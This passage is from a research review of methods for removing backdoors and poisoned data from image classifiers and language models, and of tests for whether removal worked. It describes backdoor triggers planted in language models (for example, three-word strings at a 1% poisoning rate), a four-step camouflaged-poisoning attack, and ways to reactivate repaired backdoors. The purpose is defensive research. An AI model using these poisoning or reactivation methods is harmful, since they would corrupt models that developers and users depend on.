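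ordinary loss on clean text + D(p, q) + D(q, p) + 0.1 × (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The middle terms make the model treat both texts alike, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they started.

The developer needs clean text and a good estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used a clustering detector to flag suspected poisons, then looked for words or phrases that were unusually common among them. They did not measure how many poisons the detector found or how that number affects the repair.

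They tested five language models, from the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT to three models with about seven billion parameters, on film reviews, hate speech and news topics. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. All the tasks were classification, so the results don't show what would happen with open-ended text generation. TICU came closer to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered text than the best rival method in 30 of 45 tests. The results were uneven, as the table shows. Its last column gives the share of texts from other classes that the repaired model put in the attacker's class.

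| Model, task and trigger | Accuracy on triggered text after TICU | After retraining on clean data | Texts put in the attacker's class after TICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, film reviews, rare words | 93.3% | 96.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama-2, film reviews, sentence structure | 79.4% | 79.0% | 20.0% |
| BERT, hate speech, sentence structure | 74.7% | 74.8% | 47.6% |
| Mistral, news topics, sentence structure | 46.8% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

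In the third row, almost half of the texts still ended up in the attacker's class, probably because the rewriting itself makes them hard to classify rather than because the repair failed. The retrained model was no more accurate on those texts. In the fourth row, the repair did fail. Chapagain and colleagues compare TICU's results here with those of retraining and rival methods, but not with the poisoned model's, so the figures show how much of each backdoor is left, not how much TICU removed.

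The loss of accuracy on clean inputs depended on the model. On film reviews, TICU's accuracy on these inputs was 0.8 to 2.5 points lower than the best competing method's with Llama-2, but 2.0 to 2.6 points higher with BERT.

### Removing one backdoor can disable others

Training that never shows the model the trigger tends to leave a backdoor in place. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) showed that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. This made unknown triggers seem especially dangerous, because developers already give every model safety training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) later found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable other triggers that never appear in that training.

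They used six models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, and the French-English model Gaperon, also with 1 and 8 billion. Eight backdoors came in four pairs:

- switching to French or to German;
- describing a positive or a negative situation;
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- continuing in capitals or in lower case.

Each trigger was a string of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. Bouger and colleagues inserted it into a web text after 25 to 50 words and followed it with the behaviour. They trained the Qwen and Llama models on this data for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. Each step covered 1,024 sequences, so if a sequence held one example, each backdoor had roughly 500 poisons. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues added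 only the other six to the two Gaperon models.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers took new web texts, inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of them, and left the text that followed the trigger unchanged. They trained the model on this mixture for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, which would include some 200 texts with the trigger. This was enough to suppress that backdoor. They did this separately for each of the eight triggers, starting from the same backdoored model each time, and tested every resulting model on all eight triggers, with 1,000 held-out texts per trigger.

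The effect of removing one backdoor on the other seven varied a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French backdoor, as did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing the Bob backdoor had almost no effect on the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

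All the backdoors survived a control run on the same kind of web text without triggers, so the transfer was not just forgetting through further training. This also fits the *Sleeper Agents* result, since safety training without the trigger does not penalize what the model does when the trigger appears.

The two fixed sentences were the exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, their attack success stayed near 100% after other kinds of backdoor were removed, and in both Gaperon models no other removal changed the Bob backdoor's success rate. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism in the network, but they did not test this.

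Removal hardly affected other abilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% with the backdoors and between 62.1% and 62.7% after each removal. Planting the backdoors lowered scores more in some models, with Qwen3-8B falling from 74.7% to 70.0%. Bouger and colleagues attribute this to the continued pretraining rather than the backdoors. That is plausible, but they did not check it by training the original model on the same texts without backdoors. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) recommend a similar control for repairs to image models, running the same repair on a matching model that was never poisoned. In their main test, seven of eight repairs lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, so some of the accuracy lost when a backdoor is removed can come from the repair procedure itself.

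### Why some removals transfer

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor transfers to another when it changes the network in much the same way as removing the other directly would. To test this, they fed each model texts that end in a trigger, such as the French one, and measured how far the output of each attention head and feed-forward block at the last word had moved from its output in the backdoored model. They then compared the removal under study with the direct removal of the French backdoor by adding up the differences between these distances across all components.

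For a network with just three components, the lists might look like this:

| Removal | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Distance from the direct removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (direct) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| German | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The German removal should disable the French backdoor because its distance is small, and the Bob removal should not. The real networks followed this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that disabled the French backdoor were those whose distance ended below about 300. The backdoor kept working until the distance approached that level, then failed abruptly. Across backdoors, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for Gaperon.

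These correlations are less impressive than they look. When a model stops answering the French trigger in French, its activations on texts with that trigger have to change, and the direct removal changes them for the same reason, so a successful transfer would shorten the distance whatever caused it. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction. A developer can't use it to predict whether a removal will work on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

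### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues proposed a defence based on this transfer. A developer would plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and later train the model to ignore them, hoping it would also ignore any trigger an attacker had planted. The developer could do the same with a finished model, planting new backdoors and then removing them.

The closest they came to trying this procedure on an unknown backdoor was with Gaperon. Removing the lower-case backdoor they had added also made the French and German ones from pretraining less successful. So removing a backdoor planted late can help to weaken one that has been in the model much longer.

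The other results give reasons for caution, because an attacker's backdoor might behave like the fixed sentences, which survived, or have a different kind of trigger. All eight triggers were strings of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. That can't be the whole explanation, or the fixed sentences would have failed too. But when they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one.

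The transfer grew with the learning rate and with the share of texts that contained the trigger, so a developer could raise both and plant several kinds of backdoor at once. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the defence could design a backdoor that relies on different parts of the network. The experiments show that the defence could catch some unknown backdoors, but not how many.

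### Flushing out a backdoor with ordinary data

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) also adds something to the model and then removes it, but it adds ordinary knowledge. The developer first trains the suspect model on two clean datasets together, one of general trivia questions and one of science questions. They then keep training it on the trivia while making it unlearn the science questions. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, the response or any poisoned example.

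They tried two ways of unlearning the science questions. One is gradient ascent. The other, rotation, takes the network's final internal representation of each science question, h₀, and trains the model until the representation h points the opposite way. The loss is

1 − cos(h, −h₀),

which starts at 2 and falls to 0 when the rotation is complete. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it can't grow without limit.

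The attacks used misspellings, repeated words, phrases and patterns as triggers, and the poisoned models responded with hate speech or misinformation. The perplexity figures are for simple stories, and lower is better. Locphylax is an earlier method that plants artificial triggers and then unlearns them, much as Bouger and colleagues propose.

| Method | Attack success: Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Perplexity: Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
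|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.6% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Locphylax | 13.3% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 10.6 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10.5 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

Rotation almost eliminated the backdoors. Accuracy on clean questions changed by less than two points, and perplexity rose by 11% to 25%, compared with 66% to 95% for gradient ascent. However, stories and trivia test only a small part of what a general-purpose model can do. The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested, giving Llama and Qwen about one billion parameters in the description of the experiment but eight and seven billion in the results.

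It isn't clear whether adding and removing the science questions removed the backdoors in BackFlush, because both phases also train the model on clean trivia and the comparison has no run with that training alone. Training on clean text didn't remove the backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' control, but that run was short and used web pages, so it doesn't show whether clean trivia alone would remove them in BackFlush.

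The watermark results raise another doubt, because they show that a hidden response can survive rotation. The test models carried an ownership watermark, a secret input to which the model gives a fixed response. Rachapudi and colleagues describe this as the same mechanism as a backdoor. Gradient ascent destroyed the watermark, while rotation removed the attacker's backdoors but left the watermark working, as a model's owner would want. The watermark was designed to withstand fine-tuning and editing, and an attacker could try to build a backdoor the same way.

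BackFlush also includes a test for whether a model has a backdoor. The developer starts to train a new artificial backdoor into the suspect model and a clean one, and compares their initial losses. A model that already has backdoors has a lower loss on the new one. The test requires a clean model, and a developer who has one may be able to repeat the fine-tuning from it instead of repairing the suspect model.

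*Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, which compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find the typical change that a backdoor makes to the parameters, then suppresses the parts of the suspect model that resemble it. In tests on two language models, it balanced removing backdoors with preserving ability better than six other methods, including against attacks designed to evade it. It also left clean models largely unharmed, so a developer could apply it to a model that is only suspected of having a backdoor. It should work best on backdoors that resemble those in the model pairs.

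### Finding only some of the poisons in pretraining data

None of these experiments combines a poisoned pretraining corpus, an incomplete set of flagged poisons, and a comparison of unlearning with retraining or data filtering. Thota and Nilizadeh compared unlearning with retraining when only some of the poisons were flagged, but they studied fine-tuning and used no triggers. In the Gaperon experiments, Bouger and colleagues studied backdoors from pretraining, but they knew the triggers and did not retrain.

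The missing comparison matters because unlearning could remove a backdoor that retraining would not. Suppose the developer has found half of 500 planted documents. The other 250 could be enough to implant the backdoor again, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so repeating the pretraining without the known half would probably fail, at great expense. But the 250 known documents all have the same odd phrase in the middle, which should make the trigger obvious. The developer could then insert that phrase into ordinary text and train the model to ignore it, at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining.

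Nobody in these studies tried this on the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and it would not affect a second trigger that appears only in the undiscovered documents. Their smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, so comparing this method directly with retraining would take fairly little compute.

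## How can a developer check that the poison is gone?

The most direct check is to put the trigger on new pictures and see whether the repaired model classifies them correctly. But a developer with a flagged set may know that certain examples are bad without knowing what the trigger is. The developer may also lack the true labels of those examples, which are needed to calculate corrected accuracy on them.

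Accuracy on the retain set is also hard to interpret. In the opening example, the retain set still contains 400 missed poisons labelled "airplane". If a tenth of them really show airplanes, a perfect repair changes the model's answer on the other 360. Accuracy measured against the dataset's labels then falls by 360/49,900, or about 0.7 percentage points. Schoepf and Foster point out that a developer can't distinguish this drop from real damage. A developer who rejects every repair that lowers accuracy on the retain set may therefore reject repairs that work.

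A developer who doesn't have the trigger can keep some flagged examples out of the repair and test the model on them. For example, the developer could repair the model with 80 of the 100 flagged pictures and check whether it still labels the other 20 as airplanes, choosing 20 that plainly show something else. If the repair involves further training, the developer must also remove those 20 from the training data. If the repaired model labels none of them as airplanes, its attack success rate is probably below 14%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in 95% of such tests. The check doesn't test for triggers that are absent from the flagged set.

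A developer also needs to check clean accuracy alongside attack success. In an extreme case reported in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.20% in a model that answers questions about pictures, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

A repair can badly damage one class without lowering average accuracy. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a CIFAR-100 model, reducing attack success to 0.05% and raising overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. But in each of three repetitions, one class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes easily offset. The damaged classes were not always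 the attacker's target class, and they differed between repairs, so a developer has to compare accuracy on every class before and after the repair.

### Why membership tests mislead

Researchers who work on unlearning for privacy usually check it with membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The simplest test flags an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags, say, 1% of examples that were never in the training data. After perfect unlearning, the test should also flag only 1% of the deleted examples.

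The loss on a deleted example is a poor guide to whether the poison is gone, because the right value depends on the example. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that a model retrained without one whole class should fail on that class, while a model retrained without some random clean pictures should still get most of them right. Similarly, a low loss on a patched picture of a dog labelled "airplane" suggests that the poison still has an effect, but a low loss on a Witches' Brew poison is normal because its label is correct.

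Membership inference can also miss a backdoor. It tests whether a model has memorized individual examples, but a backdoored model labels every patched picture "airplane", whether or not the picture was in the training data. If the developer compares the flagged pictures with new patched ones, the losses may hardly differ, and the developer could conclude that the model has forgotten the flagged pictures even though the backdoor still works perfectly.

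Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that failing to detect membership doesn't prove forgetting, even in the privacy setting. The membership test is trained to separate training examples from unseen ones, but the tester then applies it to examples that the model has been pushed away from. These can end up in a part of the network's feature space that the test wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound with an extra term that grows with this mismatch.

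Their alternative treats the features of the unlearned examples as a mixture:

unlearned features ≈ (1 − ρ) × training features + ρ × unseen features.

Here ρ is the estimated degree of forgetting. If one feature averages 10 on training examples, 2 on unseen examples and 4 on the unlearned ones, ρ is 0.75. The full method also compares how the features vary together, and repeats the estimate on resampled data to check its stability. Treating the unlearned examples as a mixture of the other two groups is only an approximation, and it is hard to reconcile with the argument that they may resemble neither group.

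The result also depends on which test the developer uses. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that different membership tests rank the same unlearning methods differently.

Failing a membership test is more informative than passing one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to calculate a lower bound on ε, the number in the certified-removal formula that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. The bounds were very small for certified methods, but regularly in the tens or higher for methods without a proof. At ε = 10, the formula allows some outcomes to be about 22,000 times as likely for one model as for the other. A bound that high is a serious privacy failure, but it doesn't show whether the model still misbehaves. Goel and colleagues call such audits orthogonal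 to corrective unlearning for this reason.

### The Gaussian-poison test

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test, which uses the harmless Gaussian poisons described earlier. It works as follows:

1. Before training, choose some training pictures at random. Add a different pattern of Gaussian noise, ξ, to each picture x, with standard deviation s in every pixel value. Keep the labels and store the noise.
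2. Train the model on the noisy versions along with the rest of the data.
3. Run the unlearning method with all the noisy pictures as the flagged set.
4. For each original picture x, without the noise, calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
5. Calculate the score

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s × ‖g‖),

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the two patterns pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

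If the model contains no trace of the noise, g and ξ are independent, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trace remains, the mean is negative, because training on x + ξ lowers the loss at that point, so the loss around x tends to fall in the direction of ξ. The gradient points toward higher loss, so it points slightly away from ξ.

In one ResNet-18 trained with 750 noisy pictures, the mean score was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy gradient descent. For noise not used in training, it was 0.013. Chance alone would move an average of 750 scores by only about 0.04, so the method removed roughly a third of the trace and clearly left the rest.

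The trace in a single picture is tiny. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a mean score of 0.346 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.006 between the gradient and the noise, where 0 means no alignment. For a given cosine, the score grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the test should work better on larger pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues confirmed this by varying the picture size between 26×26 and 32×32.

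They then compared the new Gaussian test with the standard loss test on their eight unlearning methods. At a 1% false alarm rate, most of the methods looked close to perfect on the loss test, but the Gaussian test detected more of the poisons and showed that no method had fully removed them. For the ResNet-18 above, the mean scores correspond to detecting about 2.4% of the poisons before unlearning and 1.8% after, while complete removal would give 1%. These rates are far too low to identify individual poisons reliably, so the evidence comes from combining hundreds of scores.

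Creating and scoring the noise took about half a minute for ResNet-18 and a minute for GPT-2, whereas stronger membership tests require training hundreds of extra models. For text, Pawelczyk and colleagues added the noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words, because it can't be added to the words themselves.

A bad score shows that traces of the deleted data remain, but it doesn't show that the model still does anything harmful. For example, fine-tuning left the Gaussian trace intact but repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisons.

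A good score doesn't mean that a real backdoor is gone either. The developer knows every noisy picture, so the test always measures unlearning at r = 1 and can't show what missed poisons do. The noise patterns are unrelated to one another, so the test also can't show whether a method generalises from known poisons to unknown ones. The noise has to be in the data before training starts, so a developer who learns of an attack afterwards can only try the method on a different model.

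### Choosing settings without a clean reference

Most unlearning methods have settings that control how strongly they change the model, and the developer has to choose them with the same imperfect measurements. If validation accuracy were the only criterion, the best setting would often be one that barely changes the model and leaves the backdoor in place. Goel and colleagues therefore use the equal weighting mentioned earlier, which scores each setting by

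½ × validation accuracy + ½ × share of flagged examples whose classification changes.

This check doesn't require the true labels, but a model's score rises with any changed answer, even from one wrong answer to another, and falls when the model keeps a right one. For example, if 10 of the 100 flagged pictures really show airplanes, a model scores lower for still labelling those 10 as airplanes.

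| Setting | Flagged pictures that change class | Validation accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Aggressive | 100 | 82% | 91% |

The mild setting repairs the model perfectly, but the aggressive one scores higher because it misclassifies ten real airplanes, even though it loses eight points of accuracy. The rule becomes more erratic as the flagged set shrinks. With a single flagged picture, changing its class raises the score as much as 100 points of validation accuracy would. A ruined model that guesses at random among ten classes could then score 55%, while a 90% accurate model left unchanged would score 45%.

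Schoepf and Foster also object that poisons in the data used to measure accuracy make a good repair appear to lower accuracy, so the search selects one that is too mild. This applies if the developer takes the validation set from the same contaminated source. A small set of carefully checked pictures would avoid the problem.

Potion's search doesn't use the accuracy term. It relies on the observation that as the threshold falls and more weights shrink, accuracy falls on both the flagged set and clean data, but clean accuracy is seriously damaged only after the trigger stops working. The developer starts with a setting that changes the model little and measures how often the model gives the flagged pictures their recorded, mostly false, labels. The search then becomes about 10% more aggressive at each step and stops when this rate has fallen to a preset share of its starting value, which Schoepf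 and Foster set at 20%.

The right share depends on how many of the recorded labels are correct by chance. In a ten-class dataset, about a tenth of randomly chosen pictures already belong to the attacker's class, and a fully repaired model should still give them that label. Stopping at 20% leaves a margin above that tenth. When Schoepf and Foster set the share below about 10%, the search had to damage the model until it misclassified those pictures, and when they set it at 50% or more, the search stopped before the trigger was gone.

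A developer should check the 20% figure against their own data before using it. If the attacker poisoned randomly chosen pictures in a two-class dataset, half of the recorded labels would be correct, and continuing the search down to 20% would force errors on correctly labelled pictures. If the attacker poisoned only pictures from classes other than the target, almost none of the labels would be correct, and stopping at 20% might leave part of the backdoor in place. Where a person can recognise the pictures, the developer can count the correct labels in the flagged set and stop the search just above their share of the set.

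The rule also doesn't limit how much accuracy the model can lose, which probably contributed to the damage Potion did to models trained on wrong labels. Checking accuracy on clean pictures after each step would catch this.

Label noise has no trigger response to measure, so developers need a different criterion. For CUTS, which first makes the model worse and then moves it the opposite way, Mozafari and colleagues check how well the model's predictions agree among neighbouring examples. A model that gave every example the same label would pass this check perfectly, so they also require the predictions to cover enough of the classes. Consistent predictions can still be wrong, particularly if two classes have been systematically confused.

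### When deletion releases an attack

A model can pass every test before the flagged examples are deleted and misbehave afterwards. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, call this camouflaged poisoning. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker adds two sets of examples to the training data, the poisons and a camouflage set that cancels their effect.
2. The developer trains on everything, and the model behaves normally.
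3. The attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage set, for example by making a privacy request.
4. The developer deletes it and retrains. Nothing now cancels the poisons, so the attack takes effect.

The earlier example of a mean shows the principle. Suppose the data contains 95 zeros, five poisons with the value 10 and five camouflage values of −10. The mean is 0, the same as for the clean data. Deleting the five camouflage values raises it to 50/100 = 0.5.

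In a classifier, the simplest camouflage is a copy of each poison with the opposite label. Take two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the linear loss −y f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. A poison and its copy together contribute

−y f(x) + y f(x) = 0.

This holds for every setting of the parameters, so training proceeds as if neither example were there. For neural networks, Di and colleagues create both sets with the gradient-matching technique from Witches' Brew. As in that attack, the labels stay correct and the target is a single picture. They demonstrated the attack on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. They describe an attacker who times a deletion request so that a content filter passes a damaging picture of a politician just before an election.

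Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack, because the attack depends on the developer carrying out the deletion faithfully. The attack also worked against an approximate method that Di and colleagues tried. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a related attack in which even requests to delete clean data can activate a backdoor.

The same thing could happen without a deletion request if a detector finds more of the camouflage than of the poisons. In the example of the mean, suppose the detector flags four of the −10s and one of the 10s. Its precision is 1 because every flagged value was planted, yet deleting those values raises the mean from 0 to 0.3.

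Developers therefore have to test the model after each deletion, including routine deletions for privacy. A targeted attack is still hard to spot, because only the attacker knows which picture to check. Developers can run many recent inputs through the model before and after the deletion and have someone inspect the classifications that changed. Retraining changes some classifications by chance, so they would also need to know how many change between two training runs on the same data.

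### Do removed backdoors come back?

A repaired model can have a very low attack success rate and still relearn the backdoor almost at once. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored image classifiers with five leading defences. They then fine-tuned each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, including a few poisoned ones, which numbered less than 1% of the poisons in the original attack.

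All five defences had brought attack success down to a very low level, but in every case the backdoor came back quickly when the repaired models were fine-tuned on 1,000 pictures, some of them poisoned. For the two strongest defences, attack success recovered on average by about 82% for the one that prunes neurons and about 85% for the one that fine-tunes the model. Models that had never had a backdoor barely learned it from the same pictures, so the repaired models must have kept part of it.

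One repair kept attack success low even after the retuning. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. A developer who knows the trigger can do the same.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by examining models on the straight line between the repaired parameters and the backdoored ones. Ordinary repairs leave the model too close to the region where the backdoor works, so a little more training is enough to bring the backdoor back. Their defence reconstructs an approximate trigger and computes gradients at a model partway along this line, which pushes the repaired model further from that region. The defence kept attack success low after retuning.

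An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the model. Min and colleagues also trained a generator that makes small changes to each triggered picture, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, and these changes brought back the backdoors in repaired models. Their first version also fooled clean models, as many small adversarial changes do, so they added a penalty to prevent this. Any test of this kind therefore needs a clean model for comparison.

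Newer defences have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retuned models that had been repaired with three leading methods. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again stayed resistant. They argue that a lasting repair requires training on something that closely resembles the backdoor but interferes little with the normal task. Their method generates altered pictures that imitate the unknown trigger and trains the model to classify them correctly. Attack success stayed low when they tried to reactivate the backdoor in models repaired this way.

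These studies tested defences that start from a small set of clean pictures rather than from flagged poisons. Whether backdoors return as easily after Selective Synaptic Dampening or Potion is still unknown. Both methods, like pruning, weaken selected parts of the network, so the pruning result is a reason to check.

Language models can recover unlearned material after fine-tuning on data that looks harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that reproduced an unlearned passage from a Harry Potter novel after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. It also cites an experiment in which training on subjects such as chemistry brought back unlearned answers about business. The paper attributes much of this recovery to similarity in sentence structure rather than topic. These cases involve knowledge, and backdoors may behave differently.

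Further training can also remove a backdoor, even when the trigger never appears in the new data. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on programming tasks removed backdoors that made a model output a fixed secret key. The paper suggests that the type of data may explain why this result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*. It counted the attack as successful only if the model reproduced the whole key exactly, so a nearly correct key would have counted as removal.

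A developer can use the retuning attack as a test by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on clean pictures mixed with a few known poisons, then doing the same to a model that never had the backdoor for comparison. If no such model exists, the developer might instead check whether the repaired model learns the old trigger much faster than a new trigger of the same kind, though none of these studies tried this.

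The test matters even if no attacker gets access to the model again, because the missed poisons are still in the developer's data. In the opening example, 1,000 random pictures from the retain set contain about eight missed poisons. A routine update on those pictures would closely resemble the retuning attack, so the developer should test for the backdoor again after every later round of training.
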